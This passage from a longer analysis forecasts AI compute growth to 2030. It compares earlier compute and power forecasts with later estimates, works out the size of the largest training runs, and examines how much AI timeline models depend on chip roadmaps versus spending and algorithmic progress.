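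Errors can also persist from year to year. In the distribution for dies, growth ranges from 1.0-fold to 1.56-fold a year. If errors are independent from year to year, good years offset bad ones, and the 2030 stock ranges from 0.7 billion to 1.4 billion H100e. If the same error repeats every year, the range is 0.5 billion to 2.0 billion. The table of inputs is based on repeated errors.

Forecast errors probably persist in part from one year to the next. New factories take years to build, so a capacity shortage can last, but the scarcest input moved from packaging to memory within a single year, which suggests that suppliers do respond. A forecaster can represent this by carrying part of each year's error into the next, and the size of that part may matter more than any other choice in the simulation.

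Some forecast errors go in opposite directions for different makers. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in the two quarters to October 2026, and Shilov reports that multiyear memory contracts accounted for most of the latest increase. If memory runs short in 2027, those contracts will protect Nvidia's supply and leave less for its rivals. Nvidia's total would then be high when Google's and AMD's are low, and treating the makers' errors as independent would make the range for the world total too wide.

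A simulation can handle both effects if it starts from the shared inputs instead of the makers:

1. Draw the packaging capacity and memory output for each year, with part of each year's error carried over to the next.
2. Draw each maker's share of those inputs, so that the shares add up to 100%.
3. Draw the speeds and ship dates, and convert the dies into H100e.
4. Subtract the retired chips and apply utilisation.

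A shortage drawn in the first step then reduces every maker's supply at once, while the second step moves chips between makers without changing the inputs available to them. The speeds in the third step should also be partly correlated, because nearly all the makers depend on the same TSMC processes.

### How past forecasts turned out

AI 2027's compute forecast dates from April 2025, so forecasters can compare its first two year-end figures with later estimates. Those for 2026 are still projections based on sales through mid-2026.

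| | AI 2027 forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million running |
| Power, end of 2025 | 15 GW | 30 GW |
| Stock, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | about 50 million sold, about 40 million running |
| Power, end of 2026 | 29 GW | about 60 GW |
| Spending in 2026 | $600 billion | about $800 billion |

AI 2027's forecast of the 2025 compute stock was 10% below the amount sold, but 12% above the amount running after a one-quarter delay. AI 2027 forecast "available" compute, which could mean either. The units also differ, because AI 2027 uses total processing performance instead of FP8 speed. By that measure, the B300s that Nvidia sold in the third quarter of 2025 alone would add about 0.7 million H100e to the actual total.

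Two errors that partly cancel also contribute to the close match. AI 2027 put the stock at the end of 2023 at 4 million H100e, while Epoch AI's sales figures from the start of 2022 add up to 1.6 million by then. Chips sold before 2022 probably explain a small part of the gap. AI 2027 then underestimated 2025 production, at 11 million H100e compared with about 13 million sold. Its stock grew 2.1-fold that year, compared with 2.9-fold for Epoch AI's, so checking only the level at the end of 2025 would miss that AI 2027's growth rate was too low.

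AI 2027's power forecast was half the later estimate, and most of the difference seems to come from what each figure includes. The forecast works out at about 0.8 kilowatts per H100e and the later estimate at 1.5. AI 2027 labels its figure as data-centre power, but its 1.3 kilowatts per H100e for 2023 equals the power of an H100 in its server, excluding storage, networking outside the server and cooling. Its 0.75 kilowatts for 2025 is likewise close to a B300's share of rack power.

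Data on new sites fit this reading. In Epoch AI's database, Anthropic's Lake Mariner, Meta's site in Aiken and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, draw 0.7 to 0.9 kilowatts per H100e, and those figures probably cover IT power alone.

The power calculation used a factor of 1.6 to account for other IT equipment and cooling. Applying it here raises the 2025 forecast from 15 to 24 gigawatts, and scaling from 18 to 20 million H100e brings it to about 27. Older chips that use more power per H100e could account for the small remaining gap to 30 gigawatts.

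The same steps nearly close the gap for 2026. Adding the missing equipment raises the forecast from 29 gigawatts to 46, and using the larger stock raises it to 58, against an estimate of about 60. The correction matters for planning electricity supply, because AI 2027's figure of 62 gigawatts for the end of 2027 would be about 100 if it covered whole facilities.

The stock forecast for 2026 will probably be about 20% below the number of chips sold and almost exactly equal to the number running. By either measure, the forecast fell by more than 10% relative to the actual stock between 2025 and 2026, because it grew 2.2-fold a year while the actual stock grew about 2.5-fold. If that difference continued until 2030, the forecast would be about half of the actual stock. The spending forecast was also too low. Epoch AI said in May 2026 that AI capital spending would approach an annualised rate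 of $1 trillion during the year, although a rate reached during the year is higher than the year's total when spending is rising.

Epoch AI's May 2026 article erred in the other direction. It forecast that the world's compute would grow about as fast in 2026 as in 2025, or roughly threefold. This would give about 60 million H100e at the end of the year, some 20% above the current estimate of 50 million, even though the forecast was made only seven months ahead. A footnote gave a range of two- to threefold, which contains the likely outcome.

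The footnote's estimate of 2.2-fold growth in new compute assumes that spending grows about 70% and chips become 30% more cost-effective each year. Epoch AI has since measured cost-effectiveness improving 49% a year, which gives 2.5-fold growth with the same spending. Extending the 3.3-fold sales growth that Epoch AI measured in January 2026 would have been less accurate, predicting sales of 43 million H100e in 2026 instead of about 30 million.

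## From installed compute to the largest training run

Only a small part of the world's compute works on any one model. The largest publicly known training run in mid-2026 was Grok 4, from the company now called SpaceXAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. The roughly 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 could have done that much work in about a day. To forecast the largest run from installed compute, a forecaster multiplies by several more factors:

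**FLOP in the run = installed compute × developer's share × share used for the run × peak FLOP/s per H100e × utilisation × seconds**

Peak speed times utilisation comes to about 340 teraFLOP/s per H100e, the speed that the DeepSeek-V3 run delivered, or 17% of the FP8 peak.

### Each developer's share

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. The last column shows each median as a share of the 16 million H100e then running.

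| Developer | Median, million H100e | 90% interval | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

Together the five used about 38% of running compute. The rest probably went to smaller developers, open-weight models and uses other than language models, such as social media recommender systems.

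OpenAI's history is the best documented, because the company disclosed data-centre power of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI converted the power into H100e using an assumed mix of Nvidia chips, and reached a similar estimate from reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. It puts OpenAI's share at 10% to 15%. The upper end assumes that chips take two quarters to install instead of one. These figures exclude the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers, which might add about 25%.

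The other estimates are weaker. The one for Anthropic relies partly on an internal memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, estimated Anthropic's capacity. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, but doesn't disclose how much of the rest DeepMind gets.

The leading developers' shares of the world's AI compute are rising. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Outside analysts expect each company to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which Epoch AI interprets as another year of roughly fourfold growth in H100e. That would give OpenAI about 7 million H100e, or 17% of the 40 million likely to be running. Contracts can also change shares. For example, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent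 all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, from SpaceXAI.

No developer's compute can grow faster than the world's for long. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with a combined 20% of the world's stock and grew a third faster than it, they would hold about 80% within five years. After that, their training runs could grow only as fast as the world's compute, unless they moved more of their chips from other work to training.

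### The share that one run gets

Developers split their compute between inference and research, and most research compute goes to work other than the final training runs of released models. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between the two. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of research compute that goes to final runs. They divided each model's training FLOP by the useful speed of a GPU to get GPU-hours, multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, and compared the result with the developer's research spending on compute.

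Final runs took 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers that published their costs when they listed on the stock exchange. The rest of the spending paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Three companies are a small sample. Final runs probably took a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

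If OpenAI's 9.6% share still held in 2025, final runs took about 5% of all its compute that year. A run that occupies 20% of a developer's chips for 90 days also takes about 5% of a year's compute, so it is roughly the largest run consistent with OpenAI's past allocation, and only if one model uses all the compute set aside for final runs. Another Epoch AI analysis splits AI power demand about equally between training, experiments and inference. That split would leave far more for training, though its training category may include many runs that Denain and Wu exclude.

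Inference could reduce these shares. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how fast all the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could serve a model like Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion weights, and fitted its estimates to 111 measured runs. The chips could generate 20 billion output tokens a second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with prompts of 128,000. The article estimates that this capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens processed by Google and other providers has been growing about tenfold. If both rates continued, demand would roughly triple relative to supply every year.

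The comparison is rough, because the token counts mix input with output and small models with large ones. Still, developers have begun to ration compute. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reported that Anthropic's subscribers were using up their limits faster at peak hours, and that OpenAI was closing its video generator, Sora, while use of its coding assistant surged.

If inference grew from half of a developer's compute to three-quarters, the compute left for research and training would halve, and so would the largest run if its share of that compute stayed the same. A developer whose fleet quadruples every year would make up the loss in six months, and one whose fleet doubles every year would need a full year.

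### The calculation for 2026 and 2030

The table uses the chips running at the end of each year. The 2030 column follows the middle roadmap path, with 1.0 billion H100e sold and about 0.85 billion running. It also assumes that the leading developer's share rises to 20%.

| | End of 2026 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Installed compute | 40 million H100e | 850 million H100e |
| Developer's share | 15% | 20% |
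| Share used for the run | 20% | 20% |
| Compute on the run | 1.2 million H100e | 34 million H100e |
| Delivered speed, at 340 teraFLOP/s per H100e | 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP/s |
| Length | 90 days | 90 days |
| Size of the run | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

The 2026 run would be about six times as large as Grok 4's. From 2026 to 2030, the largest run grows about 2.3-fold a year, well below the fivefold annual growth Epoch AI has measured since 2020. A run that finishes during 2030 would have to start with the chips available at the beginning of the year, about half as many, and would reach only about 4.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

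If only the hardware forecast is uncertain, with a 2030 stock between 0.45 billion and 2.2 billion H100e, the largest training run would use between 4 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If the developer's share, the run's share and the run's length could each also be wrong by a factor of two, the range widens to about 2 × 10²⁸ to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Decisions inside one company therefore add more uncertainty than the chip forecast does.

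### The largest single sites

Forecasters can also extrapolate the size of the largest machines. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, using automated web searches, company announcements and the Top500 list of scientific supercomputers. To be included, a system had to be on one campus and have at least 1% of the performance of the leading system when it opened. They fitted trends to the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest in FP16 when they opened.

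The performance of these leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, as the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. Hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year and power 2.0-fold. The leading system in March 2025, Colossus, had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion and drew about 300 megawatts. Extending the trends from there to June 2030 gives a system with 2 million chips that would cost $200 billion in hardware and draw 9 gigawatts. Its FP16 peak would be 2 × 10²² FLOP/s, or 20 million H100e. At 35% utilisation for 90 days, it could complete a run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

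The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and includes few of Google's TPU systems, so some leading machines may be missing. The cost projection, about $10,000 per H100e in 2030, also looks high for training in FP8. At 2026 prices, a Rubin package in its server costs $108,000, or about $12,000 for each of its 8.8 H100e in FP8. If FLOP per dollar improves by even 30% a year, the cost per H100e will fall to about $4,300 by 2030.

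The compute of the largest single data centre, which Epoch AI tracks, has doubled every seven months, faster than the leading systems in that dataset. The table compares the record-holding sites with the trend from Pilz and colleagues, interpolated between their yearly figures where necessary.

| Date | Largest site | Million H100e | Trend, million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
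| May 2026 | Meta's Prometheus | 0.76 | 0.5 |
| October 2027, projected | Google's Goodnight | 2.0 | about 1.4 |
| January 2028, projected | Meta's Hyperion | 3.7 | about 1.9 |

The May 2026 record was about 50% above the trend. The projected gap for 2028 may come mostly from a difference in units, because Epoch AI counts FP8 speed and Pilz and colleagues count FP16. A Rubin package is worth 8.8 H100e in FP8 but only about 4 in FP16, so any site filled with Rubin packages looks much larger in Epoch AI's series than it would in FP16.

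The seven-month doubling time is also a poor basis for forecasting 2030, because it comes from less than two years of data. Epoch AI's own projections for sites under construction imply a doubling time of more than eight months from May 2026 to January 2028. If capacity doubled every seven months until June 2030, one site would have more than 90 million H100e and need at least 14 gigawatts, even if FLOP per watt kept improving 40% a year.

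Developers have seldom used all of their largest machine for a single training run. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025 the largest company-owned systems had about ten times the performance the largest training runs needed. The 2026 run in the worked example uses 1.2 million H100e, probably more than any single site had that year, so its assumptions are generous.

### Epoch AI's projection of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

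Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Sevilla et al., August 2024) gives a higher figure for 2030 of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. It extends the fourfold annual growth in training compute and then checks whether power, chip production, data and communication delays would allow that growth to continue. The figure is an estimate of what is likely to be feasible if a developer is willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

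Their power calculation started from Llama 3.1 405B, a run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s that drew 27 megawatts. A run 5,000 times as large would need 5,000 times the power on the same chips over the same period. They expected three changes to cut that by a factor of 24:

- Chips would deliver four times the FLOP/s per watt, from gains of 1.28-fold a year.
- Training in FP8 instead of FP16 would double the FLOP/s per watt again.
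- Runs would last three times as long, or about 216 days instead of 72.

This left a power demand of about 6 gigawatts.

Announced hardware nearly meets the first two assumptions. Going from an H100 in FP16 to a Rubin in FP8 raises peak speed per watt of facility power about sevenfold, and the projection needs an eightfold gain by 2030. Delivered speed is less certain, because DeepSeek-V3's training, mostly in FP8, achieved no more FLOP/s per chip than Llama 3.1's did in FP16. If FP8 doesn't raise delivered speed, the projected run needs twice as many chips.

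The length of the run matters just as much. The worked example for 2030 reaches 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 90 days, and the same chips would reach 2.2 × 10²⁹ in 216 days. But the longer run would use about 12% of the developer's compute for the year, more than twice the share that OpenAI seems to have used for final runs. Long runs also delay the use of better algorithms, which is why the 2024 report concludes that runs are unlikely to exceed a year. Pilz and colleagues calculate that if durations keep growing 1.4-fold a year, the largest runs in 2030 will last 16 months.

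To estimate the power supply, Epoch AI assumed that the United States would have 30 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2030, that the best-resourced company would hold 33% of this, and that it would put 80% of its share into one training run. This gives about 8 gigawatts for the run. Both percentages are far above current practice, but the 30 gigawatts now looks much too low, because the chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 could already draw that much and most of the leading AI supercomputers are in the United States.

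Chips were a looser limit. The report estimated that one developer could have 100 million H100e for training (range 20 million to 400 million), enough for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

A later projection, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), estimates the compute of the largest training run by multiplying the cost of the largest cluster by FLOP/s per dollar and the length of the run. Its median scenario also has a $200 billion cluster in 2030, but the cost ranges from $30 billion if investors lose confidence to $1 trillion if they expect widespread automation. This 33-fold range is wider than the one for the world's chip stock.

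### Training across several sites

A developer can use more chips than one campus holds by spreading a training run over several campuses. Google's Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were reportedly trained this way. The 2024 report projected campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030 and local networks that were unlikely to exceed 10 gigawatts. It estimated that a network across the United States could have 2 to 45 gigawatts available, enough for 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

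The sites have to send each other large amounts of data to keep their copies of the model synchronized. The report found that links of 4 to 20 petabits a second, in line with existing trends, would support runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Power would therefore limit training runs before bandwidth did.

Communication inside each cluster also limits the size of a training run. Every training step takes a minimum time, however many chips share the work. Developers can process more data in each step, but beyond a certain batch size the extra data improves the model less and less. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data starts to constrain runs beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and that minimum step times block them at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP on current hardware. The first threshold is below the 2030 estimate, so 17% utilisation may be optimistic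 for a run of that size unless link speeds improve as fast as arithmetic speeds.

Construction time is another constraint. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that SpaceXAI finished the first Colossus cluster in 122 days, but that sites above a gigawatt typically take one to three years. It forecast Meta's Hyperion for late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI's newer site data projects that Hyperion will reach 3.7 million H100e by January 2028, although none of that capacity was running in April 2026.

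### Slower growth in pretraining

Pretraining is the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Each main GPT release before GPT-5 used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue this pattern, and reports that OpenAI did not follow it. The very large GPT-4.5 had disappointed a few months earlier, and Josh You of Epoch AI says that OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

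Public data can't show whether the largest training runs have stopped growing. If they had kept growing fivefold a year, a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP should have appeared by mid-2026, a year after Grok 4, but none was publicly known. Developers may have trained one without disclosing it, and Epoch AI could have missed it because it has had little data on closed models since early 2025.

Developers have also moved compute into reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Much of that work is inference, which uses the chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% of peak performance for pretraining and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. A run that split its chip time equally between pretraining at 35% and reinforcement learning at 10% would perform about a third fewer FLOP than a run that used the same chip time for pretraining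 alone. A forecast in FLOP would therefore show a smaller run for the same spending.

*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, and that natural text will run out around then. The worked example supports a milder slowdown. Once a developer's share stops rising, its largest run grows with the world's installed compute, which roughly doubles each year on the middle roadmap path. At that rate, a tenfold increase in training compute takes 3.3 years, compared with 1.4 years when it grows fivefold a year. The 2024 report was more optimistic about data, estimating that the supply available by 2030, including images, video and audio, would support runs of at least 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

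## How much AI timeline forecasts depend on hardware progress

A timeline model is a quantitative model that forecasts when AI will reach a defined level of capability. Most of these models use compute as an input, so a late or disappointing chip should push their dates back. A one-year delay to new chips pushes the forecast date back by only about three to seven months, while disagreements about how much capability or compute is needed move it by years. A sharp fall in spending would have a far larger effect than a late chip, though forecasters dispute how much of that effect better algorithms could offset.

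### Models that set a compute requirement

The oldest forecasting method is to estimate how much compute human-level AI would need and find the year when a developer could have that much. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the computing speed of the human brain as the requirement. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Moravec predicted in 1988 that AI would reach human level by 2010, then changed the date to 2040 in 1999. Kurzweil and Legg predicted the late 2020s in around 2000 and have kept that forecast.

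In 2020 Ajeya Cotra's report on "biological anchors" replaced the brain's speed with the amount of compute it would take to train a system like a brain. The report compares that requirement with the compute a developer could afford:

**effective compute = spending on the largest run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency**

Accelerator roadmaps provide evidence only about FLOP per dollar, not about algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which better methods cut the compute needed for the same result. Cotra's median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution, was 2050.

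The compute required for transformative AI is much harder to estimate than the hardware. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* derives it partly from how quickly trained people could tell AI writing from human writing. Epoch AI puts the 15th and 85th percentiles for this parameter at about 10 and 290, and calls it perhaps the most subjective in the model. The model also lowers the probability of small requirements, because training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced transformative AI. The largest known run is now about 50 times that size, so the same adjustment today would also lower the probability of larger requirements.

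Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE kept the compute requirement and added automation. Both split AI research into many tasks and estimate how much more effective compute it takes to automate all of them than to automate 20%. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up and algorithms improve, so effective compute rises faster than hardware alone would allow. GATE also models how automation in the wider economy feeds back into AI progress.

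With its original settings, Davidson's model gave a date of 2040. Because compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, the model run with newer data gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, roughly a decade earlier. The AI Futures Project doesn't separate the effect of compute on that shift from the effect of algorithms, or the effect of hardware from that of spending. GATE's median settings give a date of 2034.

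### Models that extrapolate capability

Newer forecasting models use a measured trend instead of comparisons with the brain, usually the trend in AI time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. The research organisation METR measures time horizons on software tasks. The AI Futures Project extrapolates them to estimate when a company will have an Automated Coder, an AI so capable that the company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

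Its model runs in a loop:

1. Training compute multiplied by software efficiency gives effective compute.
2. Effective compute determines how much coding the AI can do.
3. AI coders, human researchers and the compute available for experiments together determine how fast research goes.
4. Research raises software efficiency, which raises effective compute again.

Hardware progress affects timeline forecasts in several ways, because the same chips train models, run experiments and run AI coders. Even so, the AI Futures Project reports that software provides most of the progress in more than half of its simulations.

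Besides time horizons, the version published in August 2026 uses trends in the leading company's revenue and in coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In the AI Futures Project's simple version of the uplift calculation, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. On these estimates, an Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

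Uncertainty about today's uplift, which nobody has measured well, is alone enough to shift that date by more than two and a half years. The same calculation gives 44 months if the uplift is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, and 13 months if it is 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff.

This simple version has no hardware figure, though a change in compute growth would alter the doubling time. The full model includes a projection of compute, but Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, notes that the group hasn't updated it since December 2025. The latest dates therefore don't reflect Rubin's launch or the reported changes to Rubin Ultra. Halstead now expects more capital spending than he did then, which would make the dates slightly earlier. All the forecasts also assume that developers go as fast as technically feasible.

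### A forecast built on slower compute growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) addresses the question most directly. It starts by observing that, from 2019 to 2025, METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months while OpenAI's compute for research and training grew at a roughly constant exponential rate.

Their model has two equations. The time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency improves at a rate that depends on the compute spent on experiments, and further improvements may get harder to find as it rises. If experiment compute grows steadily for long enough, algorithmic efficiency settles into growing at a fixed multiple of that rate. Combining the two equations gives:

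**growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + *m*) × growth of research and training compute**

Growth rates are in logarithms. γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and the algorithms stay the same, and *m* is how much algorithmic efficiency grows for each unit of growth in experiment compute. Because the time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates, the researchers infer that γ is constant. In that case, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

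One test of whether γ is constant used two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family the algorithms are nearly the same and only the compute varies. On logarithmic axes, time horizon against compute was close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude. One shared slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. The line flattened at the top, possibly because the largest models had too little training data for their size. Correcting for that raised the explained share to 95%. The estimated γ is about 0.45, which implies that algorithmic efficiency improved about 3.5-fold a year.

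The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. It assumes that spending growth stays at its 2029–2030 rate afterwards and that FLOP per dollar keeps improving as it did from 2018 to 2025. On this path, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. The slowdown comes entirely from spending, because hardware stays on trend throughout.

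The forecast delays are:

| Milestone | Delay against the simple trend |
|---|---|
| One-week time horizon, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month time horizon, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month time horizon, 80% success | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the doublings they need come after growth has slowed. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months now and every eight months after a slowdown. Going from a one-day horizon to one working year (about 250 days) takes eight doublings. If the slowdown starts immediately, they take 64 months instead of 32. If it starts after two years, six doublings are already done, so the delay is only eight months.

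Whitfill and colleagues also published a web application that converts any path of compute or spending into a path of time horizons. Forecasters can enter a roadmap-based projection directly.

### Weaknesses of the proportional model

The model assumes that experiment compute is the only input to better algorithms. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which automated researchers improve AI faster and faster without more hardware. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is open to dispute and limit the forecast to the period before any such event.

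Compute and AI time horizons rose steadily over the same years, but this doesn't prove that one caused the other, since the number of researchers rose too. When Whitfill and colleagues added staff to the model, with OpenAI's headcount continuing to grow 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. If a company slowed its hiring along with its chip purchases, the cut would still be 50%.

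The evidence from Llama and Qwen is thin. It covers only two model families, and the researchers inferred Qwen's time horizons from other benchmarks and measured Llama's directly, but less carefully than METR usually does. The flattening at the top may also be real. When the researchers let γ fall as compute rises, the fit improved slightly and the delay for a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. If returns to compute are diminishing, the main forecast understates the delay.

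A larger problem is that the time horizon no longer doubles every seven months in recent data. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo puts the current doubling time at 4 months and his colleague Eli Lifland at 4.5. With γ at 0.45, a four-month doubling time would require effective compute to grow about 100-fold a year. Fourfold growth in compute and 3.5-fold growth in algorithmic efficiency together give only 14-fold growth. Something else must have sped up that a model fitted to 2018–2025 data doesn't capture.

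Kokotajlo attributes the above-average growth to companies scaling up reinforcement learning, which began in 2024. He expects growth to fall back towards its long-run average once reinforcement learning takes up most of training compute. If he is right, the proportional model may describe the late 2020s better than it describes 2026.

### If compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommends growth of four to five times a year as the baseline for training compute. If growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, roughly the rate at which installed compute grows on the middle roadmap path, the logarithmic growth rate would halve, and the proportional model would lengthen a four-month doubling time to eight months.

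The answer changes if algorithmic progress doesn't slow when compute growth does. The table is based on the estimate of 3.5-fold annual algorithmic progress and the assumption that equal growth in effective compute always produces equal growth in the time horizon.

| What happens to algorithmic progress | New doubling time | From a one-day to a one-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Slows in proportion to compute | 8 months | 64 months |
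| Slows, but hiring continues | 7.3 months | 58 months |
| Continues at 3.5-fold a year | 5.4 months | 43 months |
| Speeds up to 7-fold a year | 4 months | 32 months |

In the last row, algorithmic progress fully offsets the slowdown, because twofold growth in compute and sevenfold growth in efficiency give the same 14-fold total as before. Sevenfold progress is about 55% faster than 3.5-fold on a logarithmic scale. Much of the dispute over slower compute growth is about which row is right.

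Growth in training compute can also slow even if growth in hardware and spending does not. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that frontier training compute has grown 4.8-fold a year, but only 3.2-fold with the length of runs held fixed. If no run lasts longer than a year, Epoch AI expects growth to drop to the lower rate around March 2029, with a 90% interval from February 2028 to November 2030. Applying the proportional rule to that drop would lengthen a four-month doubling time to 5.4 months. This probably overstates the effect, since a developer that can't lengthen its runs would still have the same chips and could use more of them for experiments.

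### Hardware and spending compared

If compute grows fourfold a year and FLOP per dollar improves 1.35-fold, the rate in AI 2027, then spending must be growing almost threefold. In logarithms, hardware supplies 22% of the growth:

**ln 1.35 ÷ ln 4 = 0.30 ÷ 1.39 = 0.22**

At Epoch AI's more recent rate of 49% a year, the share is 29%. The next table shows how changing only one of the two rates affects a four-month doubling time under the proportional rule.

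| Case | Spending growth | FLOP per dollar growth | Compute growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.96-fold | 1.35-fold | 4-fold | 4 months |
| Chips improve less than planned | 2.96-fold | 1.2-fold | 3.6-fold | 4.4 months |
| Chips stop improving | 2.96-fold | none | 3-fold | 5.1 months |
| Spending growth halves | 1.48-fold | 1.35-fold | 2-fold | 8 months |
| Spending stays flat | none | 1.35-fold | 1.35-fold | 18 months |

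If price-performance stopped improving, compute growth would slow much less than if the annual multiple on spending were halved. The two aren't fully independent, because investors may lose interest in chips that stop improving. Hardware progress also accounts for a larger share of compute growth as that growth slows. Once compute grows only twofold a year, a 1.35-fold annual gain in FLOP per dollar accounts for 43% of the growth, and a 1.49-fold gain accounts for 58%. Roadmaps therefore matter more to forecasts for the 2030s than to forecasts for 2027.

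AI 2027 splits the growth differently. It forecasts that the leading company's compute will grow about 3.4-fold a year, because the world's stock grows 2.25-fold and the company's share of that stock grows 1.5-fold. In logarithms, better chips account for a quarter of the total, greater production for about 40%, and the company's rising share, which is unrelated to any roadmap, for a third.

### A one-year chip delay against the other inputs

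Neither the AI Futures Project nor METR varies chip ship dates in its published sensitivity analysis, but the effect of a delay is simple to estimate. If every new chip arrived a year late and spending stayed the same, FLOP per dollar would always be a year behind. Compute would then be 26% to 33% below plan, depending on whether FLOP per dollar improves 1.35-fold or 1.49-fold a year. A developer whose compute quadruples every year would make up that shortfall in about three months, while one whose compute doubles every year would need five to seven. If capability depends only on compute, a forecast capability milestone would be delayed by the same amount.

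The error in the whole hardware forecast is larger. The 2030 stock could differ from the middle path by a factor of 2.2 in either direction, or about 14 months of growth when the stock doubles every year.

Uncertainty about the capability required is larger still. Kokotajlo asks whether an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of one month or 100 years at 80% success. The two are about ten doublings apart, which is 3.4 years at a four-month doubling time and 6.8 years at eight months. In April 2026 he cut his estimate of the requirement from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that brings the date forward by about six months, a shift as large as a one-year chip delay would cause. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group mainly attributed these changes to a faster time-horizon trend, results from new models and the lower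 requirement, and did not list hardware as a main reason.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (Thomas Kwa, 2026) reduces the AI Futures Project's 33 parameters to 8. In the model, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then its annual growth slows from twofold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. Software efficiency initially grows fivefold a year. The model's median date for 99% automation is mid-2032.

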